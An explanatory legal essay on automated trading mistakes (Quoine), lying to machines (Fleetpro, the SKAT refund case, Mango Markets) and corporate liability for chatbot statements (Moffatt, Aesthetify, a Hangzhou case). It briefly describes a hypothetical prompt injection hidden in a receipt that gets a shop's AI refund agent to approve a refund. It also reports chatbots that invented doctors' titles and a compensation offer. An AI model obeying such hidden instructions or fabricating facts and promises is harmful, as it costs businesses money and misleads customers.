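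### Must a programmer be a prophet?

The law scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised Thorley's approach on the Oxford Business Law Blog in November 2019, while the appeal judges were considering their decision, and Quoine drew the judges' attention to the article. Low and Mik argued that a person who does not know that a contract exists cannot know of a mistake in it, however gross. If the court looked only at the parties' own knowledge when the contract was made, anyone who traded by program would be immune from the law of unilateral mistake, which they thought could not be right. But they did not think the court could rely on the programmer's knowledge instead, because that would credit someone in the past with knowledge of a future mistake, "a la Nostradamus". A comment in the Singapore Law Review describes the same timing problem, because the knowledge has to exist before the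 contract forms and the people involved here could learn of the mistake only afterwards.

The majority answered that programmers did not have to predict the future, because the relevant knowledge was of a type of mistake, which a programmer could have in advance. Suppose the owner of a vending machine sets it to keep the change of anyone who presses the wrong button. The owner is taking advantage of a mistake even without knowing who will press it or when. The majority also quoted two other commentators, Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, who had suggested that a programmer's state of mind can be treated as continuing until someone changes the code in a way that is inconsistent with it.

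This deals with the person who sets a trap, but it does much less about the immunity that worried Low and Mik, because most people who write trading programs are not setting traps. They choose extreme fallback prices for a mixture of reasons, or for no reason they could later recall, and under the majority's test they can keep any gains from an accident.

### Lord Mance and the reasonable trader

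Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore as an international judge, dissented but agreed with the majority on most issues. He accepted that the sales were between B2C2 and the borrowers, that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel, and that it was hard to find a mistake about a term when two programs had mechanically followed their instructions. He did not want to extend the common law to cover the case, because a void contract could harm an innocent third party who had bought the bitcoin before anyone noticed the mistake.

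In human terms, though, he thought the mistake was as fundamental as the one in *Digilandmall*. He turned to equity and proposed that the court ask whether any reasonable trader on the exchange who knew what was happening, or had happened, could have attributed the trades to anything but a gross error. If not, and if reversing the trades would harm nobody, he thought the contract should be voidable.

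Lord Mance found the answer obvious on the facts. Thorley's judgment did not mention the email, which Lord Mance thought the most revealing document in the case. Boonen had testified that when he saw the trades he checked for errors, found none, and thought that something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Lord Mance replied that this belief cannot have lasted "more than a second", because Boonen's company was connected to 15 exchanges, which would have shown him that nothing of the kind had happened.

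Lord Mance's main objection to the programmer test was that it ignored the state of the market on the night, which would normally be the most important evidence. If a seller mistakenly quotes a price per pound when the trade deals per piece, a buyer who knows the market will spot the mistake at once. The programmer test excludes that comparison with the market, since the programmer was thinking about prices in general, months earlier. Lord Mance saw no reason why handing the trading to computers should exclude it. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think that traders had agreed to accept whatever their machines did in such extraordinary circumstances.

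He was not troubled by Quoine's carelessness, although Thorley had listed seven things Quoine could have done to protect itself. Mistakes usually involve some fault, and the same failure could occur without any, for example if a mouse ate through the cable connecting the Quoter Program to the exchange. He found unconscionable conduct in B2C2's attempt to keep the money once it understood how the money had arrived. That also removes the difficulty in *Digilandmall*, because a person who learns of a mistake afterwards has something on their conscience. He cited an English case he had decided himself, in which a man bought a car, received a valuable personal number plate with it by mistake, and refused to return the plate.

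The majority had already rejected a similar idea from Quoine, which had asked the judges to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trades, knowing what was then known. The majority called this "wholly artificial". It said the parties had committed themselves to contracts without knowing whether these would form or at what price, and had not bargained for a right to review them, so the court should not give them "another last look" at the terms. If algorithmic trading needed a more fundamental change in the law, that was for the legislature.

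Lord Mance denied that his test involved any such imaginary negotiation, since it concerned actual trades in the real market. He thought it more artificial to judge a contract made in April 2017 by what someone had expected in June 2016. The parties could have dealt with the problem in their terms, but that is true of nearly every mistake, and of misrepresentation and duress, and the law still gives relief in those cases.

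The judges' underlying disagreement was over what people agree to when they let a program trade for them. The majority thought that they accept its results, at least while it works within its settings. Lord Mance thought that they accept only ordinary results and rely on the law for the rest. The majority's view gives more certainty. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and a trader needs to know whether a profit is safe to spend. Nobody argued that these sales should prevent a reversal, but in another case such sales might. Lord Mance's test is also easiest to apply to an extreme price, like the one here, which was 250 times too high. If a price were a third above the market, reasonable traders would disagree about whether something had broken, and anyone who lost money in a fast market could try to argue that it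 had.

His test suits the actual case better. Both sides knew within hours that the trades came from a breakdown, and B2C2 had given up very little. It seems a reversal would have defeated no legitimate expectation of B2C2's, except that trades described as "irreversible" would not be reversed.

### Three versions of B2C2

Suppose the trades are the same but B2C2's people knew different things.

If Boonen had written to his partner in June 2016 that nobody would ever pay 10 BTC for an ether unless an exchange had broken, and that he was setting the price for when one did, he would have met the majority's test. He would have known that only a mistaken party would accept the price, and he would have meant to profit from the mistake. It would not matter that he could not say which exchange would fail.

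Quoine might still lose at common law. The borrowers' mistake would still be about the exchange, not a term, and the silent party in *Statoil* had also known of the error. Quoine could point out that the majority's comparison with a stranger's lie assumed that the person making the offer was innocent. It would have a better chance in equity, because Boonen's conduct looks unconscionable on any view, but it would have to persuade the court to settle the question the majority left open and to extend relief to mistaken assumptions. Lord Mance would set the trades aside even without the letter.

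Suppose Boonen writes the code innocently, but on 18 April an employee sees that Quoine has stopped quoting, realises that forced purchases may soon reach the deep price, and lets the program run. Under Thorley's rule, the employee's knowledge would not count, because only the programmer's state of mind in June 2016 matters. Under the majority's rule, it would count if the employee knew before the contracts formed and meant to take advantage, so noticing at midnight would be too late. An employee who suspected the truth and avoided checking would probably count as knowing, because *Digilandmall* treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge.

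The case is harder if a B2C2 employee notices that the order book is thin but does not know about the deep price, while Boonen knows about the price but not the glitch. The majority did not say whether a court may combine what the two know. They referred to someone who keeps the program running in order to take advantage, which suggests that a court may not, since neither person has formed that intention. If B2C2 did have the necessary knowledge, Quoine would again face the question of whether equity covers this type of mistake. For Lord Mance, the employee's knowledge would merely bring the case closer to an ordinary one, in which one party knows of the other's mistake and says nothing.

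In the actual case, the operator knew nothing, and the two tests give opposite results. Under the majority's test, the trades stand. A more extreme price would change the evidence but not the test. If Boonen had kept his original deep price, which was close to infinity, he would have struggled to explain why anyone would accept it except by mistake.

Lord Mance considered the trades voidable only because nothing but an error could explain them. If a flaw in bitcoin had been discovered that evening and destroyed most of its value, 10 BTC might have been a fair price for an ether, and a reasonable trader who saw the trades would not have suspected an error. A court might also refuse to set the trades aside if innocent third parties had acquired the bitcoin in the meantime. B2C2 had recognised the error by the next morning, and Lord Mance did not decide what should happen if a reasonable trader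 would have recognised it but the particular trader would not.

### Who took the risk?

Dhanoa agrees that B2C2 should have won but argues that the Singapore courts were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. That criticism fits Thorley's judgment better than the appeal, where the majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Dhanoa would first ask whether the party complaining of a mistake took the risk of it, a question drawn from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*.

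Under the *Restatement*, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the agreement puts it on them, if they went ahead knowing that their information was limited, or if the court finds it reasonable to place it on them. This test would help B2C2, because the borrowers had agreed that the exchange could close their positions at prices they would not know in advance, and Quoine's risk statement, though it did not change the contract, had warned that a thin market might mean "a very unfavorable price". But accepting the risk of a bad market price is not obviously the same as accepting the price that a broken exchange produces. The case would still be hard under the *Restatement*, but the argument would be about what the borrowers had agreed to, which is easier to prove than what a programmer was thinking ten months earlier.

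An exchange can settle the matter in advance through its terms. When the disputed trades took place, Quoine was already considering a clause that would let it reverse abnormal trades, but it did not adopt one until September 2017, five months later. Thorley thought that Quoine would probably have avoided all liability if such a clause had been in place.

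## Can a machine be deceived?

The borrowers in *Quoine* were mistaken, but nobody had lied to them. In other cases, people do lie to software. Someone enters a discount code they have no right to use, or claims a tax refund they are not owed, and an automatic process accepts it without anyone considering it. If the owner of the process sues in England, the natural claim is *deceit*, the civil wrong of causing loss by a fraudulent statement.

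### What the victim must have relied on

A claimant in deceit must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact (a *representation*). The defendant must have known it was false, or not cared whether it was true, and must have meant the claimant to act on it. The claimant must have acted in *reliance* on the statement and lost money as a result. The statement need not be the only reason for what the claimant did, but the claim fails if the claimant would have done the same without it.

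Judges long assumed that a victim of deception had beliefs. In 1903 an English judge defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe something false, and on that definition nobody can deceive a cash machine. English judges still disagree about how aware a human victim must have been of the false assurance. In *Leeds City Council v Barclays Bank* (2021), a council said it had entered into a contract in reliance on an implied assurance that the bank was not rigging interest rates. The judge held that the council could not have relied on an assurance it had never thought about. Later that year, in *Crossley v Volkswagen*, another judge let car buyers pursue a claim over concealed emissions results, although they had presumably never thought about cheating.

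A diner who orders a meal implies that he means to pay, but the waiter probably never thinks about it. Mr Justice Andrew Baker took up this standard example in the High Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025). He suggested asking what the waiter would have done if the diner had said he did not intend to pay. The waiter relied on the implied intention if he would have refused to serve the diner, but not if he hated the restaurant and would have served him anyway. This test does not depend on what the waiter was thinking, so a court can ask much the same question about a machine.

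### A discount for airline pilots

An English judge first directly addressed whether a machine can be deceived in *Renault UK v Fleetpro Technical Services* (2007). Renault offered a discount on new cars to members of the British Airline Pilots Association and their immediate families, and Fleetpro ran the scheme. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that Fleetpro ordered 217 cars in ten months, and only three of the orders came from eligible buyers. Fleetpro's sole director, Russell Thoms, had passed the discount on through a website to internet brokers, who resold the cars to the public.

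Thoms emailed each order to a Renault sales executive with the code "BALPA" or the number 46172, which marked it as a pilot's. The executive printed the email and his assistant typed the order into Renault's computer, which applied the discount and ordered the car from the parent company in France. The judge, Richard Seymour, called the assistant "the last human brain in contact with the claim" that the order qualified.

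In *Renault UK v FleetPro*, the judge saw no objection in principle to holding that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant, if the machine is set up to process the transaction differently than it would with the correct information. Renault's computer met this condition because entering a particular code triggered a discount.

A similar scheme with Microsoft had produced five sales in three years, and Seymour concluded that two of Renault's own employees had either understood what Fleetpro was doing or deliberately ignored it. Their knowledge could have counted as Renault's, which would have made it hard for the company to claim it had been deceived. Seymour avoided this result by following a 1914 decision that a person who commits deceit cannot defend himself by showing that the victim's agent knew the truth. Renault could therefore rely on the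 false code in its computer despite what its staff knew.

Renault's claim still failed because it had proved no loss. It had claimed almost £700,000, but it had made a profit on every car, and most of the cars would never have been built without Fleetpro's orders. The ruling about machines therefore did not affect the result.

### Relying on a statement before anyone makes it

Eighteen years later, Baker agreed with Seymour and explained more fully how a process without a thinking human in it can rely on anything. Suppose a lender's website asks applicants to tick a box saying that they have never been bankrupt, and the software rejects any application without the tick. The people who designed it made the tick a condition because they expected it to be a statement of fact, so they were relying in advance on statements that nobody had yet made. When an applicant ticks the box falsely and the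 software approves the loan, the lender has relied on that applicant's statement. Baker called this *systemic reliance*. Like the *Quoine* majority on knowledge of a mistake, he looked to the people who set up the system.

Baker applied the same reasoning to people who work like machines. If a clerk's whole job is to check for the tick, the lender relies on the statement even if the clerk misunderstands it or never considers its meaning. Baker rejected some defendants' argument that the principle in *Fleetpro* applied only to computers. But he added that if the clerk's own reading of the form had influenced the decision, the court would have to examine the clerk's mind instead of the design.

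English courts infer that a false statement caused the victim's action if it was likely to do so, and this presumption is very hard to rebut if the statement was fraudulent. An organisation may therefore win without calling its system's designers as witnesses. If the system requires every applicant to submit a document containing a statement relevant to payment, a court may well infer that the designers required the document because of that statement.

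### Refunds from the Danish treasury

Baker developed this reasoning in a case about refunds paid by the Danish tax authority, then known as SKAT. Danish companies had to withhold 27% of their dividends as tax and pay it to SKAT. Some foreign investors, such as American pension funds, could claim the tax back under treaties. Between mid-2012 and mid-2015, SKAT paid 4,170 refund claims that are now known to have been invalid, totalling just under 12.1 billion kroner (about £1.4 billion).

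The claims came from *cum-ex* trading, in which a buyer agrees to buy shares on or before the day a company declares its dividend but receives them only after the company has recorded who will be paid. Such a buyer may get a compensation payment in place of the dividend. In the schemes devised by Sanjay Shah, founder of the London firm Solo Capital, and others, the trades cancelled one another out and involved no real shares. The firms holding the investors' accounts issued notes showing a dividend-related payment, and agents sent these to SKAT with its refund form.

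SKAT sued in London for deceit and on related grounds, and Baker dismissed every disputed claim after a trial lasting 108 court days. He gave two separate reasons. The first, which does not concern machines, was that the investors' agents had for the most part never made the false statements SKAT complained of.

SKAT argued that each claim implied that the investor had owned the shares under Danish tax law when the company declared the dividend, had therefore received the dividend, and had been paid net of tax withheld by the company. The papers contained no such words. The form was headed "Claim to Relief from Danish Dividend Tax", and applicants did not have to certify that they were entitled to anything. Baker reasoned that a person who asks for a refund is making a claim, which the authority can accept or refuse on whatever terms it chooses, and is not asserting that every legal requirement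 has been met. The only possible exception was in 2,938 of the claims, where the agents' covering letters may have implied, falsely, that the company had withheld tax.

SKAT might have done better with a simpler allegation. Baker said that its argument might perhaps have supported an implied statement that the investor had owned shares and earned a taxed dividend on them, but SKAT had not pleaded that, and he would not decide a case it had not brought. This part of the judgment therefore depends heavily on how SKAT's lawyers framed the claim. A differently drafted claim, or one brought by an authority with a more explicit form, might succeed on this point.

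### Why the authority had not relied on anything

The second reason was reliance. Almost all the claims went through one man, Sven Nielsen, who had learned the work informally from his manager in the 1980s. By 2015 he was handling 70 or 80 a day. He checked that the figures were consistent, that there was proof of the investor's tax status at home, and that the agent had authority to act. He then entered the claim for payment. He paid no attention to the covering letters.

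Nielsen said in his witness statement that he had understood the papers to confirm share ownership and had trusted them. After hearing him in cross-examination, Baker found that Nielsen's work had been purely clerical and that the meaning of the papers had played no part in it. SKAT's case on the covering letters therefore failed, and because a false statement might have been found only in those letters, so did the whole claim. Baker still considered in full whether SKAT would have relied on the statements, if they had been made, through the design of its process. His acceptance of systemic reliance was therefore unnecessary to the result, as Seymour's ruling had been.

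SKAT called nobody who could say who had designed the refund process or what they thought the papers would tell them. Baker thought that it must have had senior officials who knew, and he counted their absence against it. What he needed was evidence that people with authority over the process had regarded the form and the note as stating facts that justified payment, and had been content with a clerical check for that reason. SKAT relied on the presumption instead, and the evidence from its own files rebutted it:

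- In 2006 a French trading company claimed 405 million kroner, more than half the tax withheld on one company's entire dividend. Officials recognised that the usual papers revealed nothing about the underlying trades, and one of them wrote that the forms had been insufficient for years. SKAT eventually paid.
- It then simplified the form, dropping a requirement that the Danish company certify the tax it had deducted.
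- In February 2012 an official wrote that he did "not dare" to put a number on the losses from unjustified refunds.
- The disputed claims on Carlsberg's 2015 dividend came to 75% of all the tax on it. Baker thought this impossible if anyone had been looking for real shareholders.

He concluded that SKAT knew the papers did not show who was entitled to a refund and paid anyway. On a version of the waiter question, he found that SKAT would still have paid if an agent's letter had openly said that the investor had received a compensation payment and not a dividend. In *Fleetpro*, by contrast, an order without the code would not have got the discount.

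SKAT's witnesses said that the authority had trusted people to do the right thing. Baker doubted that the process worked that way, and held that in any event a general trust in applicants is not reliance on the particular statements alleged. This is the weakest point of the decision from a victim's perspective, because an office that pays on request presumably assumes that people don't ask for money they have no right to. If SKAT had alleged that applicants stated they were entitled to the money, it would have had to persuade the court both that a bare request amounts to such a statement and that its officials had cared whether it was true. The second would have been difficult to prove after the 2012 email.

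SKAT failed because no false statement had influenced it. Baker described its controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", but taking advantage of them was exploitation, not deceit. A careless official who believes a false statement can still recover, because, as the High Court's *Press Summary* (2025) points out, it is no defence to fraud that the victim should have spotted it. Shah had told a television interviewer that if a sign in the street said "please help yourself", he or somebody else would, a remark Baker thought candid. Baker rejected Shah's evidence that he had believed the refunds were valid and found him dishonest in several respects, but accepted that he had not thought anyone was telling SKAT anything untrue.

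The decision may not stand. SKAT obtained permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027, according to the law firm Dechert's note *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026).

SKAT has meanwhile won in New York over refund claims of the same kind. On 31 August 2026 the Second Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld a jury's verdict that two couples and pension plans they controlled had defrauded SKAT. They owe $476 million, according to Law360's *Investors Can't Escape Danish Tax Fraud Case, 2nd Circ. Says*. They argued, among other things, that American courts do not enforce other countries' tax laws. The judges replied that SKAT was recovering the proceeds of fraud, not collecting tax, according to Hughes Hubbard's *SKAT Wins Second Circuit Appeal Affirming $476M Victory*, an announcement by SKAT's American lawyers. The two outcomes do not strictly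 conflict. Baker had already said that earlier foreign rulings against some of the defendants rested on other laws and perhaps other evidence, and that he had to reach his own conclusion.

### A cash machine cannot consent

Prosecutors have sometimes avoided the question of deception by charging theft. In the Australian case *Kennison v Daire*, a man closed his bank account but kept his card and used it to take $200 from a cash machine. The machine was off-line, so it could not check whether the account existed. The bank had programmed it to pay anyone with a card and the matching number when it was off-line.

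The man argued that the bank had consented because its machine had paid him as the bank had programmed it to. The High Court of Australia held that the bank had not agreed to pay a person with no account merely by programming the machine in a way that made the fraud easy. Nobody with authority to agree for the bank had done so, and the judges saw no reason to treat the machine as though it were a person with that authority. They upheld his conviction for larceny, the old common law name for theft.

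*Kennison* and *Fleetpro* both favour the machine's owner, but for opposite reasons. In *Fleetpro* the machine stood in for its owner, so a lie to the machine was a lie to the owner, whereas in *Kennison* the machine could not stand in for the bank, so its payment did not count as the bank's decision. The Australian reasoning in *Kennison* does not depend on a false statement, which makes it better suited to cases involving weak controls. It would probably not have helped SKAT, because an employee whose job was to approve claims had approved each one.

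Legislatures have dealt with the problem more directly. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false representation to a device that responds to it without human intervention, and the prosecution need not prove that anyone believed it. In New South Wales, the criminal definition of deception includes causing a computer or other machine to make a response that the person has no authority to cause. Under a definition like this one, the argument is about what the person had permission to do rather than what anyone believed. Even so, according to the Australian law firm Stacklaw, an appeal court in 2016 quashed the convictions of a customer named Moore and acquitted him. He had withdrawn some $2 million he did not have, and a trial court had jailed him for obtaining it by deception.

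### Two American prosecutions over automated trading

Prosecutors in the United States have charged people who took money from trading systems that run on blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain. In these systems a program holds customers' money and carries out trades or loans by fixed rules. The usual charge is *wire fraud*, a scheme to obtain money by false statements sent electronically. The statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision, but the Supreme Court made clear in 1999 that prosecutors need not prove that the victim relied on it. The dispute therefore tends to be over whether the defendant made a false statement.

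In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself on the Mango Markets platform to drive up the price of its token. He then used his inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other customers' money, which prosecutors say he never meant to repay. He called it a successful and legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set aside the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. He also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud.

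DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes Judge Subramanian's reasons for the acquittal. Prosecutors said that Eisenberg had promised to repay by pressing a button marked "borrow". Subramanian found no evidence that the button carried any such obligation, since the platform had no terms of service and the label could as easily have been "access collateral". Prosecutors also said that Eisenberg had represented his collateral as valuable. Subramanian replied that the platform had measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had made no false statement to it.

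The Mango ruling resembles Baker's treatment of the Danish form, since in each case the judge refused to find that someone had made a statement the system's owner never required. But SKAT's officials had long known that their papers showed very little, whereas Mango's software relied on the price of the collateral, which Eisenberg had manipulated. In their appeal brief of 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that the platform's user guide defined borrowing and required interest, and that the software was no different in substance from a program a bank uses to approve loans. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported.

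The case against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who studied at MIT, involved something closer to a false code. It concerned Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a batch of transactions every twelve seconds. A participant called a *validator* proposes each batch. Many validators use software that relies on an intermediary to keep a batch's contents secret until the validator has signed a commitment to it. This prevents the validator from seeing the trades and rearranging them for its own profit.

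Prosecutors alleged that in April 2023 the brothers placed bait trades that drew other traders' automated programs into buying thinly traded tokens. One of the brothers' own validators then sent the intermediary a defective signature that looked like a commitment, and the intermediary's software released the batch's contents anyway. The brothers allegedly rearranged the batch to sell their own tokens to the programs, making about $25 million in seconds and leaving the programs with almost worthless assets. The prosecution treated the signature as a lie to a machine that would have kept the contents secret without it, which is very like Seymour's condition. The defence said that the brothers had outplayed predatory trading programs within the rules of the system and had made no false statement to anyone. The jury could not agree, so the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, and prosecutors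 then asked for a second trial.

### Proving what a system relied on

An organisation that sues for deceit in England because its process paid out wrongly has to identify the false statement, then prove that the process would have gone differently without it and that someone set the process up that way because of what the statement meant. A lender with the bankruptcy box can do this using its form, its code and a memo from whoever designed the check, but SKAT could not do any of it.

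A learned system makes it no harder to prove what the software was told, and may make it easier to prove that a false statement caused its decision. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent decide on refunds, and a customer writes falsely that a kettle arrived broken. The log records the message. If the shop has kept the same version of the model and the same instructions, it can run the request a hundred times with the false statement and a hundred times without it. If the system pays in 95 of the first runs and 10 of the second, that is better evidence of cause than most human witnesses could give. If it also pays in 90 of the second, the statement made little difference and the shop is in SKAT's position. A shop that has since updated the model, or did not record what else the system had read, may be unable to run the test.

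The third step is the difficult one. If the shop's managers instructed the system in writing to refund only damaged goods, they plainly had claims of damage in mind, and the instruction can serve as the evidence from the system's designer that SKAT lacked. If the shop trained the system on thousands of past decisions and left it to find the pattern, nobody chose a claim of damage as a condition of payment. For this reason, Dechert argues that organisations that can't explain how their systems were designed will struggle to prove reliance. The system's own explanation of why it paid could not reliably replace evidence of its design.

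A court could apply the presumption, which is strong where the lie was deliberate, and leave the defendant to prove that the sentence made no difference. It could also decide that the second step is enough. Baker's restaurant example suggests this approach, since he asked only what the waiter would have done. But he described systemic reliance as involving a system designed as it was "because the view was taken" that applicants would be making the statement, and no court has yet had to decide whether training can take the place of that view.

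Some tricks that work on machine-learning systems contain no statement of fact. For example, a customer might hide a line of text in an emailed receipt telling the shop's AI agent to approve a refund, and the agent might obey. An instruction is neither true nor false, but the shop could argue that the hidden line implied its author was entitled to give orders, much as the signature in the Peraire-Bueno case allegedly implied a commitment. If a court rejected that argument, the shop would have no claim in deceit. It might still recover the money as a mistaken payment, and the customer might have committed a computer misuse offence.

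## Is a company bound by what its chatbot tells a customer?

In the refund and discount cases, a person gave false information to a machine. More often, a company's software gives a customer false information, and the customer spends money because of it. The customer can argue that the software's words were a promise, which the company must keep under contract law, or that they were a false statement the company made carelessly, so it should pay for the loss. *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the best-known ruling on a chatbot, was about a careless statement, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline had promised anything.

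### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the lower rate, and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reproduces this answer from a screenshot.

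The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the airline's website. Under the policy on that page, passengers could not apply after completing their travel. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket for $794.98 (all sums in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An airline employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they had discussed when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before the flight home, so the travel was arguably not yet complete, but nobody seems to have raised this point. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but pointed to the link, and the airline did not pay.

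Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided it without an oral hearing. Moffatt had not named a legal ground, but Rivers understood the complaint as *negligent misrepresentation*, a civil wrong with five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care. It must have made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and made it carelessly. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

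Rivers found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and its representative had conceded that the chatbot's answer was misleading. Rivers held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. The reliance caused the loss because Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

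Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted $380 each way as the market value of the flights and added the taxes and charges that Moffatt would have paid anyway. He calculated that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, so the airline owed $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Rivers made two $10 arithmetic errors. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36 and the first reduced fare to $464.23, so Moffatt should have received $20 more.

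The award gave Moffatt roughly the fare that the chatbot had described, but damages for a false statement will not always do that. The bereavement fare was real, and a correct answer would have led Moffatt to claim it before flying. But if a chatbot invented a discount for teachers, a teacher who paid the ordinary price would have a flight worth what it cost, and might recover nothing on Rivers's measure. To get the discount, the teacher would have to show that the company had promised it.

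### What the airline argued

News reports often say Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a legal person. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, reports that the airline maintained the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Air Canada's recorded argument was that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and it gave no reason. Rivers wrote, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity", and called this a remarkable submission, but the separate-entity theory was his own reading of the airline's unexplained argument. As worded, that argument would also protect the airline from liability for the mistakes of its call-centre staff, for whom it is vicariously liable.

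In the email exchange *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academics Daly, Allan and Low (2024) tried to work out where the airline's argument had come from. Paul Daly noticed that an employee had represented the airline, possibly one without legal training, since the tribunal generally does not allow parties to be represented by lawyers. Barry Allan wondered whether the airline had in mind the defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for automatic search results. Kelvin Low, a critic of the programmer test in *Quoine*, thought Rivers was plainly right. He thought a company could use any technology it liked to make statements, but should expect to be liable if they were false.

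The decision binds no other court. The academic who began the exchange called it low-level and thought its analysis superficial. National Magazine's *What does the Air Canada's chatbot case tell us about AI liability?*, from the Canadian Bar Association, predicts that small claims courts will not write the rules on AI and corporate liability. Rivers also did not find out what kind of software the chatbot was, because Air Canada told him nothing about it. The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman later added a note to his commentary, citing the same magazine, that the airline had not used AI to develop the chatbot. If so, a person had probably written the wrong answer in advance, which makes the case more like one about a misprinted leaflet than one about a language model that makes up a policy.

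### Whose carelessness?

Rivers's main reason was that a chatbot, though interactive, is still part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for everything on its website. This makes the chatbot's answer Air Canada's own statement, but it does not show that Air Canada was careless, because a company can publish a false statement after taking every sensible precaution.

Rivers made only two points about carelessness. The airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. These points concern what Moffatt could reasonably believe, but they don't identify anything the airline did wrong. The fault might have lain with whoever wrote the answer, an outside supplier, or a manager who changed the policy and forgot to update the chatbot, but Rivers did not say which. Sookman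 regrets this omission and suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot.

Rivers could have reached the same result with better reasoning. When the airline failed to produce its bereavement fare, he assumed that the evidence would not have helped it. He could have reasoned the same way about whether the airline took care with its chatbot, since only the airline knew how it had built and checked it. He did not say that he was doing so, so a company that produces its test records can argue that *Moffatt* does not cover its case.

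### The clinic that did explain its chatbot

Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment business, tried roughly that defence two years later and lost. It is associated with two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, who have their own reality show (DLA Piper, 2026). On 3 April 2025 a visitor to its website asked the chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments". Neither man has completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

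The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify for an injunction under unfair competition law over false answers that the company's chatbot gave about two doctors. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave its judgment on 12 May 2026, and the association has published it. Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, with no human decision behind any answer. It said nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also said a contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own web texts, which contained nothing false about the doctors.

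The judges accepted that no human being had decided on the individual answers, but they found a human decision in the earlier choice by the company and its contractor to put this chatbot on the website and set it up as they did. The German Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 2021 about a program that assembled contracts from customers' entries. The Hamm judges noted that the older program used text blocks written by people, but thought that this made no legal difference. They also held that Aesthetify controlled its chatbot, because it had been able to correct the false answers. After the association complained, the company had the system instructed to answer neutrally about specialist status and added a filter that suppresses the word *Facharzt* (specialist), and the false answers stopped.

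Aesthetify also argued that it could not have foreseen the error. The judges replied that foresight matters when third parties misuse a service that a business provides, such as an online marketplace, and that a chatbot is not a third party. They said the company would have lost even if foresight did matter, because people choosing a cosmetic doctor will obviously ask about qualifications, the law is strict about health, and a careful business would have realised that the chatbot might invent an answer and blocked such answers before launch. The judges thus identified an easy precaution that the company should have taken, a finding missing from *Moffatt*.

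This kind of ruling is easier to get than damages, because the association only had to show that the answers could mislead consumers into a decision, not that any patient had believed them or lost money. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. The outcome may change. In June 2026 the judgment was not yet final, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions were new, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

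### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court had decided differently in December 2025, in what Chinese lawyers describe as the country's first case over an AI *hallucination*, a false output that looks plausible. The defendant ran a general-purpose assistant built on its own language model. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked it about applying to a college, and it gave false information about one of the college's campuses. When he objected, the assistant repeated the claim and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After he pasted in the college's own admissions information, the next reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

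Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The judgment was still not public in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), but a newspaper account, Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), explains the reasoning in detail.

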